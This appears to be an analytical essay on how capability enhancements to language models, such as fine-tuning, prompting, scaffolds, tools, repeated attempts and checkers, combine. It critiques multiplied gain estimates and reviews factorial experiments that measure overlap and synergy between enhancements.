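The gain of 130 measures what reinforcement learning added to a model that was already fine-tuned, so multiplying the gains doesn't require assuming that reinforcement learning would have helped as much without fine-tuning. It still requires assuming that the gain from fine-tuning doesn't change with scale.

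The ratio of 130 compares GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion and 175 billion parameters. The smaller model with both enhancements did better than the larger one with fine-tuning alone. The rule therefore requires the gain from fine-tuning at 175 billion parameters. Nobody could have measured a gain of 30 at that size, because the comparison would require an unenhanced GPT-3 thirty times larger. Since the largest model available had 175 billion parameters, the gain of 30 must have come from a fine-tuned model with about 6 billion parameters or fewer.

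The figure of 3,900 therefore implies a comparison with a prompted GPT-3 of about 5 trillion parameters, which nobody had trained. The judges' preferences directly support only a CEG of over 130 for the pair, and the remaining factor of 30 is extrapolation. The 1.3-billion-parameter model with both enhancements beat the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, which in turn beat the prompted one.

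Prompting improved GPT-3 more than a 130-fold increase in size did. Multiplying by this gain as well would raise the product to over 500,000 and imply a comparison model with more than 600 trillion parameters.

Davidson and colleagues also objected that the figure was based on people's preferences, which favoured the model because reinforcement learning had trained it to produce answers people prefer. On three benchmarks covering truthfulness and summarising, the smallest InstructGPT outperformed the largest GPT-3, which again gives a CEG of over 130 without any multiplication. Many other language tests showed little or no improvement.

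### Three gains on the same mathematics test

Multiplying gains might seem safer when they all come from one test. Davidson and colleagues' paper contains three estimates for GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

| Enhancement | CEG on GSM8K | Models with the enhancement | Models without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9 | PaLM, 62 billion parameters | PaLM, 540 billion parameters, with a standard prompt |
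| Verifier rating 100 solutions | Over 26 | GPT-3, 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on GSM8K problems | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, fine-tuned on GSM8K problems |
| Fine-tuning on scientific and mathematical text | About 5 | Minerva, a fine-tuned PaLM | A line fitted to PaLM's scores |

The product is 1,170. It doesn't estimate the gain for any particular model, because the three figures have different starting points.

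The verifier's gain of 26 is conditional on fine-tuning with 7,500 GSM8K problems. Neither of the PaLM models behind the other two figures had this fine-tuning, so 26 is neither the verifier's stand-alone gain for PaLM nor its conditional gain on top of chain-of-thought prompting. The solutions in the verifier's training data averaged about 200 tokens, long enough to include the working, so the fine-tuned GPT-3 had probably already learned to write out its reasoning. Prompting it to do so might add much less than a factor of 9.

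The two models also differ in scale. Judging by parameter count and amount of training text, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM took roughly 27 times as much compute to train as the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3. Multiplying the gains assumes that the verifier would help the larger model as much as it helped the smaller one.

To get a valid product, researchers would add the enhancements to one model one at a time and measure each gain at the scale the rule requires. Minerva comes closer to this, because Davidson and colleagues estimated its CEG both with fine-tuning alone and with majority voting added. On GSM8K the CEG rose from 5 to 6, so voting multiplied it by 1.2.

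On MATH, a harder set of problems, the same two techniques raised the CEG from 1,700 to 1,200,000, a factor of about 700. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high and suspected that the straight line they had fitted did not describe how scores grow. Adding enhancements in sequence solves the problem of mismatched baselines, but it doesn't correct a poor conversion from points to compute.

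### Discounting the product

Davidson and colleagues doubted that gains generally multiply. They suspected that several enhancements for the same task bring diminishing returns, so the combined CEG is well below the product of the separate CEGs. They had little confidence in their own estimates for combinations, and few studies reported results for enhancements both separately and together.

One of their arguments was that multiplying would quickly produce an extremely high CEG. That is a good reason to distrust the product, but it doesn't show that the enhancements overlap, because errors in the individual gains multiply too. If five estimates are each double the true value, their product is 32 times the true value even if the enhancements don't overlap.

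Lifland and colleagues tried to correct for overlap with a formula. They estimated a total CEG for each of the five kinds of enhancement and sorted the totals from largest to smallest. They left the largest unchanged, raised the second to the power 0.6 and the third to the power 0.36, and continued multiplying the exponent by 0.6 for each remaining total. Then they multiplied the results together. They called 0.6 arbitrary and chose it partly by checking which answers looked reasonable.

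Their totals for late 2023 were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The plain product is about 860 million, which the formula reduces to about 45,000, an overlap ratio of 0.52. This still seems far too high for an average task, which is what they meant to describe. The formula can't correct individual gains that were too large to begin with. It also rules out synergy, because every exponent after the first is below 1.

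Lifland and colleagues reported one combination whose gains seemed to multiply almost fully. They had expected the search scaffold LATS to make ReAct, a simpler scaffold that alternates reasoning with actions, largely redundant. But on HotpotQA they estimated gains of about 400 for LATS alone, about 4 for ReAct alone and about 1,800 for both, slightly more than the product of 1,600. They cited this as a reason to discount combined gains less, though they noted that it was a single data point.

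It may not even be evidence of that. Davidson and colleagues' figure of 400 for LATS was its gain over ReAct. If Lifland and colleagues used the same figure, 400 is a conditional gain, and multiplying it by ReAct's own gain would give roughly the total for the pair whether or not the stand-alone gains multiply.

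## What happens when enhancements are tested alone and together?

To find out how two enhancements combine, researchers need four scores for the same model on the same tasks: with neither enhancement, with A alone, with B alone and with both. Each combination is called a cell. The interaction, in points, is

interaction = (both) − (A alone) − (B alone) + (neither)

It is zero when the gains in points add, negative when there is overlap on that scale and positive when there is synergy.

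Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks with neither enhancement A nor B, 60 with A alone, and 65 with both. B adds 5 tasks on top of A, but these three scores don't show whether B would have added more without A. The interaction is −15 if B alone brings the model to 60, and +3 if B alone brings it to 42.

A factorial experiment tests every combination of enhancements. Each extra enhancement doubles the number of combinations, so five enhancements have 32 and ten have 1,024. On a test with 100 tasks, trying each task once with every combination of ten enhancements would take more than 100,000 runs.

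Estimating an interaction also takes more data than estimating a gain. When a model solves about half of 100 tasks, its score has a typical chance error of about 5 points. The error rises to about 7 points for a gain, which is the difference between two scores, and to about 10 for an interaction, which combines four. The interaction of −15 in the example could therefore easily be due to chance. Using the same tasks in every cell reduces the error, because much of the variation in task difficulty cancels out.

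### What cheaper designs miss

The smallest design adds each enhancement to the bare model separately, which takes six cells for five enhancements and gives their stand-alone gains. Removing each enhancement separately from the full system also takes six cells and gives the conditional gains.

Adding enhancements one at a time can mislead, and so can removing them one at a time. Suppose a group of tasks requires both a search engine and a calculator. Neither tool alone improves the score of 40, but together they raise it to 60. Adding each tool alone makes both look worthless. Removing each from the pair makes each look worth 20 points, although the pair together is worth only 20. With two search engines that do the same job, each looks worth 20 points when added alone and nothing when removed from the pair.

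Researchers can run both designs for five enhancements with 12 cells. If an enhancement's gain differs between the bare model and the full system, it must interact with at least one of the others, but these results don't show which.

A fractional design tests a carefully chosen subset of the possible combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used eight of the 16 combinations of four components in a coding agent. The selection formula gives the bare agent, the full agent and all six pairs of components. Each component is present in four combinations and absent from four. The other components are balanced across those two groups, so interactions between pairs don't distort the component's average effect.

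With only eight cells, the design can't separate the interaction between one pair of components from the interaction between the other two. No cell has just one component, so the design doesn't measure stand-alone gains directly. Based on the average effects, the researchers predicted that a set of three components would do best. That set was not among the eight cells, so they tested it separately. Anyone estimating a model's maximum should also test the predicted best combination, because the prediction may be wrong.

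Testing every combination of enhancements may still reveal little about how they interact. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) tests all eight combinations of three mechanisms that might let injected material contaminate a tool-using system. Contamination was always 0% when one particular mechanism was absent, so those four combinations gave no information about how the other two interact. Capability tests have the same problem when every system without a particular component scores close to zero.

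### Early evidence from Minerva and AlphaCode

Two systems from 2022 provided much of the early evidence on combinations. Neither came with a complete set of cells.

For Minerva, Davidson and colleagues estimated the CEG on GSM8K, MATH and two other tests, with and without majority voting. The last column of the table shows the second estimate divided by the first.

| Test | CEG of fine-tuning | CEG with voting added | Factor from voting |
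|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics questions) | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| OCWCourses (university science problems) | 67 | 2,400 | 36 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | 700 |

The table doesn't include voting without fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the gains from the two enhancements multiply or overlap. On MMLU-STEM, voting multiplied the CEG by 2.4 when added to fine-tuning. If voting alone also had a CEG of 2.4, the two gains would multiply exactly, but if it had a CEG of 5, they would overlap.

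The largest values are also unreliable because they depend on extending the fitted line, which Davidson and colleagues themselves distrusted, beyond the largest model. On MATH and OCWCourses, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters outscored an ordinary one with 540 billion, which supports a CEG above 67 for fine-tuning but doesn't show how far above. The factor of 700 is therefore poor evidence that voting and fine-tuning reinforce each other.

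AlphaCode wrote programs for coding competitions. The version described here generated 1,000 candidate programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the example tests and submitted ten. A problem counted as solved if any of the ten was correct. Its developers started with a model with 1 billion parameters and added six improvements one at a time, keeping each one when they added the next.

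| Improvement added | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | |
| Additional training objective (filling in hidden words) | 6.6% | −0.1 |
| Tempering | 7.7% | +1.1 |
| Tags and ratings | 6.8% | −0.9 |
| Value conditioning | 10.6% | +3.8 |
| GOLD, a different fine-tuning method | 12.4% | +1.8 |
| Clustering similar programs before choosing | 12.2% | −0.2 |

The developers added six enhancements one at a time, testing seven of the 64 possible combinations. The score rose by 5.5 points in total, but each enhancement's measured contribution depends on the order in which they were added. Three of the six lowered the score when added, which doesn't show that they were useless. The smallest changes could be due to chance, and value conditioning might have gained less if tags and ratings hadn't already been in place.

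With all six enhancements, a model with 300 million parameters solved 7.5% of problems, more than the larger model solved without them. The larger model took about six times as much compute to train, so the CEG of the whole set is above 6. That bound is modest for six enhancements, since many single enhancements in the same paper have higher estimates. But the starting system already filtered its candidates and used other techniques, and there are no figures for the gain from each enhancement alone to compare with the total.

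### Two additions to an office agent

By 2026, researchers were publishing experiments that tested every combination of the enhancements they studied. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, documents and file storage, and varied two additions to the scaffold. The first, called skills, is a set of files explaining how to operate each service. The second, called the meta prompt, is a list of ten rules about working safely and completing the task.

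Five pairings of a model with a scaffold have scores for all four conditions: neither addition, each one alone, and both together. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The last column, calculated from the other scores, shows what both additions would achieve together if they repaired failures independently.

| Model and scaffold | Neither | Skills | Meta prompt | Both | Interaction | Both, if independent |
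|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenClaw | 0 | 22 | 26 | 39 | −9 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 2 | 26 | 27 | 41 | −10 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 8 | 55 | 62 | 58 | −51 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 0 | 58 | 58 | 56 | −60 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 10 | 56 | 59 | 61 | −44 | 80 |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Li and colleagues report "main effects" of +47 points for skills and +54 for the meta prompt. These are the gains from adding each component alone, which raised the score from 8 to 55 with skills and to 62 with the meta prompt. A main effect usually means the average of a component's gains with and without the other component. By that definition, the main effects are 21.5 points for skills and 28.5 for the meta prompt, because adding skills to the meta prompt lowered the score by 4 points and adding the meta prompt to skills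 raised it by only 3.

Adding the two stand-alone gains to Pro's starting score predicts an impossible 109%. Even a perfect score would have counted as an interaction of −9, so the figure of −51 exaggerates how badly the additions combine. But independent repair predicts 81%, still well above the measured 58%. For Pro and Sonnet, the overlap is too large to be explained by the 100% limit on scores.

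Flash-Lite's result was much closer to the independent prediction. Li and colleagues describe its two gains as approximately additive because neither interaction was statistically significant. But the 95% interval for its success rate on OpenClaw with both additions is 21% to 57%, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate interaction.

The success rates come from only 20 tasks, with five attempts at each. The starting scores were near zero because the agents lacked basic information about the services. On OpenClaw, 39% to 65% of the runs without either addition ended within three steps. Much of each stand-alone gain therefore comes from getting the agent started. Li and colleagues wrote the meta prompt after studying Flash-Lite's failures on an earlier run of largely the same tasks, and they caution that gains on new tasks may be smaller.

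Other pairings in the study are missing some scores. Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw went from 0% with neither addition to 63% with both, but the researchers didn't test either addition alone. GLM-5 scored 48% with skills alone and 60% with both, but as with Minerva, there is no score for the meta prompt alone.

The interaction also depends on which outcome is measured. On 24 separate safety tasks, Li and colleagues counted harmful actions, such as forwarding confidential files. Flash-Lite on Gemini CLI took harmful actions in 0% of attempts with neither addition, 48% with skills, 13% with the meta prompt and 33% with both. Adding the meta prompt to an agent that already had skills therefore reduced harm, and it also raised task success. The interaction for harm was about −28 points, which is good because lower rates are better on this measure.

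### All 32 combinations of five components

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested every combination of planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component is a block of text in the prompt, so the memory component is an instruction to keep track of facts already found rather than a separate database. The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on 100 questions from HotpotQA. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

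Tool use alone scored best. Liu then repeated some combinations with ten random seeds, which gives a much better estimate than a single run.

| Combination | First run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tools, structured reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| Tools, planning, structured reasoning, reflection | 0.254 | 0.170 |
| Tools, structured reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
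| Tools, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 |

Tools alone beat the full set by 0.056 on average and in eight of the ten runs, a difference that would be unusual by chance (p = 0.023). This is good evidence that the full set was not the best system for this model and test. The table also shows that a single run can be misleading. The combination that came third in the first run had the lowest average of the 11 combinations whose repeated results Liu lists.

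On GSM8K, the best combination was tools, structured reasoning and reflection. It scored 0.43, compared with 0.24 for all five components together and 0.22 for tools alone. These results come from one run of 100 questions, and 0.43 is probably somewhat too high because it is the highest of many noisy scores.

Liu reports that some smaller combination matched or beat the full set in every setting. This comparison favors the smaller combinations, because it sets the best of many scores against a single score. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the best combination scored 0.441 and the full set 0.372, but the difference was not statistically significant. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model from Anthropic, adding the other components to tools made almost no difference (0.396 for tools alone, 0.398 for the full set). The evidence that extra components do harm is therefore strongest for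 the small model.

Liu also fitted a model without interactions, in which each component changes the score by the same amount in every combination. It accounted for 91.6% of the variation in the 32 HotpotQA scores. Adding a term for every pair of components raised this to 93.7%, but made the model worse at predicting the scores of combinations left out of the fit. Liu concludes that practitioners can assess each component independently.

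This conclusion is too strong. The 16 combinations with tools averaged 0.204, and the 16 without them averaged 0.043. This difference accounts for about 86% of the variation, calculated from the published scores, so a model based only on whether tools were present would already fit well. Fixed gains for the other four components account for only about 40% of the remaining variation. The rest is a mixture of chance and interactions between components, which can't be separated with one run per combination.

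The combinations without tools also lacked the command for submitting an answer, which partly explains their low scores. As in the contamination experiment, half the cells contain little information about how the other components interact.

Whether structured reasoning seems to help can depend on how it is tested. In the first run, it raised the bare model's score by 0.05, lowered the score of the model with tools by 0.07, and raised the score of the model with the other four components by 0.07. A researcher who tested it by adding it to an agent with tools would have reason to leave it out, while one who tested it by removing it from the full agent would have reason to keep it. Over ten runs, however, the loss with tools shrank to 0.02, so much of this reversal may be due to chance.

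The same caution applies to the study's clearest case of synergy. Structured reasoning and reflection each lowered the first-run score when added to tools separately. If those losses simply added up, the three together would score about 0.145, but they scored 0.271, which is 0.126 higher. Using the ten-run averages, the surplus is only 0.045, and the three together still score slightly below tools alone. Liu calls the synergy exploratory and found almost none on GSM8K.

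### Tools for formal mathematics

A larger experiment shows more clearly how enhancements overlap. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, had GPT-5.2 translate 400 graduate-level theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. They varied three tools: draft translations from a specialised model, error messages from Lean's compiler, and a search for existing definitions. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and a judge model rated it as having the same meaning as the original.

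| Tools | Faithful, without compiler feedback | Faithful, with compiler feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No other tool | 19.75% | 61.25% |
| Drafts | 24.50% | 58.75% |
| Search | 33.00% | 62.00% |
| Drafts and search | 36.00% | 60.50% |

Search added 13.25 points alone but only 0.75 when compiler feedback was already available, an interaction of −12.5 points. In this case, the gain from search alone is a poor predictor of how much it adds to a good system. If the two enhancements had fixed failures independently, together they would have reached about 68%, again more than the measured 62%.

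The paper reports a main effect of +6.8 points for search, but this averages a gain of 12.4 points without compiler feedback and only 1.2 with it. The 1.2-point gain is the relevant one for someone building the strongest system. The full set scored 1.5 points below the best combination, a difference of six theorems out of 400, which is too small to show that the draft tool lowers performance.

The cell with no tools also gave the model only one attempt, while the agents with tools could take up to 24 steps. Part of each tool's stand-alone gain may therefore come from the extra steps, which would make the overlap look larger. Comparing the agent with compiler feedback to the agent with both feedback and search avoids this problem, and still shows almost no gain from search.

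### Pairs whose interaction changes with the test

*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested two additions to a small agent on three sets of questions that require several web searches. The first was a library of short programs that step in when the agent is about to make a familiar mistake, such as answering before it has read any evidence. The second was help from another model, called the teacher.

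| Test | Neither | Programs | Teacher | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.5 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 64.5 | −14 |
| 2Wiki | 34.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 70.0 | −32 |
| MuSiQue | 20.0 | 27.0 | 24.0 | 34.0 | +3 |
| Average | 31.2 | 51.0 | 50.7 | 56.2 | −14.3 |

Together, the teacher and the programs gain less than the sum of their separate gains on the first two tests, and slightly more than the sum on MuSiQue, the hardest. That excess is too small to rely on, especially without uncertainty intervals. The comparison also isn't quite clean, because the teacher's role changed. It chose among the programs when they were present, but must have helped in some other way when they were absent, and the agent then consulted it 3.2 times per question instead of 1.1.

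A second set of four cells in the same paper comes closest to additive gains. The library could grow during training, and two filters could check each new program: an automatic test that it ran properly and a review by the teacher. Average accuracy was 36.3% with no filter, 48.8% with the automatic test, 47.2% with the review and 60.3% with both. The gain from using both filters was only 0.6 points more than the sum of their separate gains.

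That average combines very different results. The interaction was −15.5 points on HotpotQA, +14 on 2Wiki and +3.5 on MuSiQue, so the two gains were not additive on the first two tests. The filters mostly prevented damage. A library that didn't grow at all scored 59.3%, nearly as much as the growing library with both filters. The result is better evidence of how two safeguards combine than of how far two enhancements can raise a model's maximum.

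### The combinations nobody has tested

In these experiments, enhancements overlap more often than they reinforce each other. The overlap is largest where either enhancement alone brings the model close to the best score anyone obtained, and adding the separate gains would then greatly overestimate the combined gain. The system with every component was often not the best, so finding the maximum requires testing smaller combinations too.

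These few examples don't show how often enhancements overlap in general. They cover only short factual questions, math word problems, theorem translation and office chores in simulated software, and Liu's agents could take at most four steps. None of the experiments covers a project lasting days, where planning or memory might matter more.

None of the factorial experiments compares results with and without fine-tuning, or varies the number of attempts. A well-funded group with the model's weights would combine fine-tuning and multiple attempts with a good scaffold, so the combinations that matter most for such a group remain untested. The experiments also don't measure how scores rise with training compute, so their results, which are in points, don't give the overlap ratio for compute gains.

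Better software may make broader experiments easier. *AgentSpec* (2026) gives the memory, reasoning and reflection modules of agents in simulated or physical environments a common interface, so researchers can swap one module while keeping the others fixed. The number of combinations to test will still double with each added component, and each combination will need enough runs to distinguish an interaction from chance.

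## Why do some gains overlap while others reinforce each other?

Two enhancements overlap when one leaves less for the other to do, or when each makes the other less effective. They reinforce each other when one makes the other more useful. The cause matters for estimating a model's maximum because only some overlap disappears with a larger budget or on longer tasks.

### Repairing the same failures

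The simplest reason gains overlap is that both enhancements fix the same problem. In the office-agent experiment, Li and colleagues found that agents without the skill files made more than a thousand errors by inventing commands. A scaffold can supply some of the same missing information. With neither skills nor the meta prompt, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 30% of attempts in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and in 1% in OpenClaw. Li and colleagues attribute such leads to built-in tool definitions, which should matter less once an agent has the skill files. With both the skills and the meta prompt, the gap between OpenClaw and a developer's own scaffold was at most 6 percentage points in all four comparisons.

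A second enhancement also has less to add when the score is near its ceiling, which can be well below 100% if the remaining tasks need something that neither enhancement supplies. Li and colleagues suggest that such a ceiling explains why Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached roughly 55% to 60% with either addition and gained little from the other. But the benchmark has only two tasks, out of 44, that every model failed in every condition. Even if both were among the 20 tasks that measure success, they would lower the ceiling only to 90%, so a ceiling near 60% would have to be specific to these models. Alternatively, the two additions may have fixed the same failures.

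### What training has already supplied

An enhancement adds little if the model learned the same behaviour in training. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on GSM8K with three small models from 2024. Mathstral was tuned for mathematical reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B had no such specialisation, and Qwen2.5-7B was a general model with improved reasoning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The last column, calculated from the scores, is the share of failures that the phrase "Let's think step by step" removed.

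| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Best result with human-written examples | Failures removed by the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 20% |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 14% |

Llama sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. On one problem it began with a wrong answer of 16, worked out the correct 15, and then went back to 16. Mathstral reasoned step by step on the same problem without prompting, so the phrase had less to change. The phrase also removed a smaller share of the failures that remained, so a ceiling effect alone doesn't explain the smaller gains. But the three models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

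The human-written examples helped Llama but lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues think that copying the style and format of the examples distracts a model that already reasons well. Formatting can also distort scores. After seeing one example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for answers in the dataset's format, but 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer. An evaluator who added every familiar enhancement to these models would have underestimated two of them.

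Reasoning models may still benefit from some kinds of scaffolding. In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini with the reasoning model GPT-5-mini on economics questions scored from 0 to 10. Asking the model to commit to an analytical framework before solving the problem raised GPT-4.1-mini's score by 0.21 and lowered GPT-5-mini's by 0.63. Asking it to state principles, make predictions and then decide lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 0.40 and raised GPT-5-mini's by 0.31. Singh suggests that committing to a framework interferes with the deliberation a reasoning model already does. But that wouldn't predict the gain from the second method, and eight questions are too few to settle why the effects differ.

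### Competing for space

Enhancements can also compete for a limited number of tokens. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, added a prompt asking for reasoning. At one level of difficulty, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7%. At the level that required answers in JSON, a structured format for computer programs, the share of valid answers collapsed for 11 of 13 models. Mistral-7B's fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. According to the paper, the reasoning used up tokens the models needed for the JSON. If so, a higher token limit would remove much of the conflict, and the conflict would not lower the maximum for someone who can pay for longer answers.

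Liu proposes a related cause, "context-window crowding", for the losses in the experiment with 32 combinations, but says no mechanism is confirmed. To test whether length alone was responsible, Liu replaced real components with meaningless text of the same length. Agents with four real components scored 0.177, compared with 0.024 for those with padding. Liu concludes that content matters, not the number of tokens.

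I don't think this control answers the question. The padded agents scored about as low as agents without tools, so the padding probably replaced the tool instructions too. A better test would keep the tool instructions and add padding. Liu's agents could also write no more than 256 tokens per step, so following instructions to plan, reflect and take notes may have used up tokens they needed for the task.

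Liu's analysis of individual questions is more informative. On 19 questions, tools alone did well but the full set of components failed. On 13 of these, adding at least one component to the tools was safe, but adding another caused a failure. This suggests that particular instructions conflict with particular questions, though chance may explain some of the differences.

### When one enhancement needs another

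Synergy is likely when one enhancement produces something that another depends on. For example, an agent that builds machine-learning models uses a set of operations to draft and improve programs, and a search method to choose which program to work on next. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports an earlier finding by Toledo and colleagues that, with fixed operations, sophisticated search did not do significantly better than simple greedy search. *ScienceFlow* (2026) likewise describes the benefits as marginal. This may be because better search can't help much if the operations rarely produce better programs. To establish synergy, researchers would also have to show that sophisticated search helps once the operations improve.

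*Battery-Sim-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that estimates a battery's parameters by running simulations over many rounds. With Qwen2.5-32B and the full scaffold, the average error was 3.33%. It rose to 6.64% when the researchers replaced the detailed feedback with a single number, and to 32.94% when they removed the memory of earlier rounds. Without that memory, the agent presumably can't build on earlier feedback, however detailed. The scaffold also needed a capable enough model, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had an error of 30.08% even with every component.

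Because these tests removed components from a complete system, they don't show what memory or feedback would achieve alone. The researchers did give richer feedback to a conventional numerical optimiser, and its error rose from 1.00% to 3.68%. That supports their view that feedback isn't enough without the rest of the scaffold, but it is one case and the optimiser isn't a language model.

### Many attempts and a way to choose

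Repeated attempts and a checker are the clearest example of enhancements that reinforce each other. Suppose a model has an independent 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt. If it makes 100 attempts and submits one at random, its expected score is still 5%. A perfect checker with a single attempt also leaves the score at 5%, because there is no other answer to submit. With both, the system fails only if all 100 attempts are wrong, which has a probability of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so it succeeds about 99.4% of the time.

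Each enhancement adds zero points on its own, which is a CEG of 1. Adding the points or multiplying the CEGs would therefore predict no improvement from the pair, but the actual gain is 94.4 points. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had already pointed out that repeated sampling depends on finding the correct answers, which may be 1% or less of the samples.

Without a checker, a system can choose its answer by majority vote. This works when the model's errors are scattered, but if one wrong answer is more common than the right one, more attempts make that wrong answer more certain to win. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time, and voting reached 45%, with little improvement after 64 attempts. A perfect checker would have reached 88%,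 the share of problems on which at least one attempt was right.

The gap between voting and a perfect checker can be much smaller. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered 150 questions 16 times each. Voting scored 78.4%, and the sample contained the right answer in 87.7% of cases, so a perfect checker could have added only about 9 points to voting.

A checker that accepts wrong answers limits the score no matter how many attempts the model makes. Suppose the checker in the illustration accepts every right answer but also accepts 5% of wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer it accepts. Each attempt has a 5% chance of producing an accepted right answer and a 4.75% chance (0.95 × 0.05) of producing an accepted wrong one, so the submitted answer is right only 51% of the time. Cutting the false acceptance rate to 1% raises this to 84%. Rejecting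 right answers does less harm. A checker that rejects half of them but never accepts a wrong one would still give a score of 92% after 100 attempts, and more attempts would raise it further.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that an imperfect checker limits the gain from repeated attempts at programming tasks. The study used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker and a more thorough set to determine which programs were correct. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the thorough ones. Some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When a wrong program counted against the score, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with computation treated as free. The models tested are old, but the limit applies to any model whose checker accepts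 wrong answers.

Correlated attempts also lower the combined score. Suppose 5% is an average over many tasks, and the model has a 10% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest. A hundred attempts with a perfect checker would then solve about 50% of the tasks instead of 99.4%. Bay and Yearick prove that the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − s)^n for n attempts with average success rate s, gives an upper bound whenever attempts are correlated. In their data, almost all of the correlation came from differences in difficulty between problems, and repeated attempts at the same problem were almost independent.

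Using different models may not make their errors independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice.

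*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) considers the same problem for repeated attempts by one model in a mathematics competition. It calculates that with a correlation of 0.3 between errors, eight attempts are equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. The paper reports that giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy did not solve the problem. Bay and Yearick use the same formula only to calculate how precisely repeated attempts measure average accuracy. In their analysis, the success of voting depends on whether the most common answer is right.

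### Short tasks and long tasks

Synergy can also arise when any uncorrected error makes a task fail. Suppose an agent doing such a task has a 10% chance of error at each step. Two enhancements each halve the error rate, so it falls to 5% with either one and 2.5% with both. This table is again an illustration, and its last column adds the two separate gains to the starting score.

| Length of task | Neither | Either one | Both | Sum of gains predicts |
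|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 59% | 77% | 88% | 96% |
| 19 steps | 14% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| 50 steps | 0.5% | 7.7% | 28% | 15% |

The same pair overlaps on 5-step tasks but shows synergy on 50-step tasks, where the combined gain is almost twice the sum of the separate gains. Without either enhancement, a 50-step attempt contains five errors on average. One enhancement reduces this to 2.5, which still leaves few attempts free of errors. Adding the second reduces it to 1.25, and many more attempts succeed. On a 5-step task, either enhancement alone prevents many of the failures, which leaves fewer for the other to prevent.

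The gains combine differently when measured by the length of task the agent can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the chance of getting a step right. In the illustration, this length is about 6.6 steps with neither enhancement, 13.5 with either one alone and 27.4 with both. Each enhancement roughly doubles the length whether or not the other is present, so the gains multiply almost exactly. The overlap and synergy in the table come from scoring tasks of a fixed length.

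The calculation assumes that the second enhancement halves the errors the first leaves. If both prevented exactly the same errors, the agent with both would still succeed on only 7.7% of 50-step tasks. The calculation also assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake and that its error rate stays constant.

Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate often rises as a task goes on. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. When the researchers planted mistakes in the earlier answers, the models made more mistakes later, though Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not. For models that are affected, an enhancement that prevents early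 errors should also prevent some later ones, so its gain on long tasks could be larger than in the illustration.

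## How does the spending limit change the estimate?

An estimate of a model's maximum needs a limit on tokens, money or time, because without one, weak and strong models alike would score close to 100% on any task with checkable answers. Language models usually give every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts almost any written answer would eventually turn up, and a perfect checker could identify it. Models differ in how much they can do within the limit.

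### Reasoning longer, trying again and working longer

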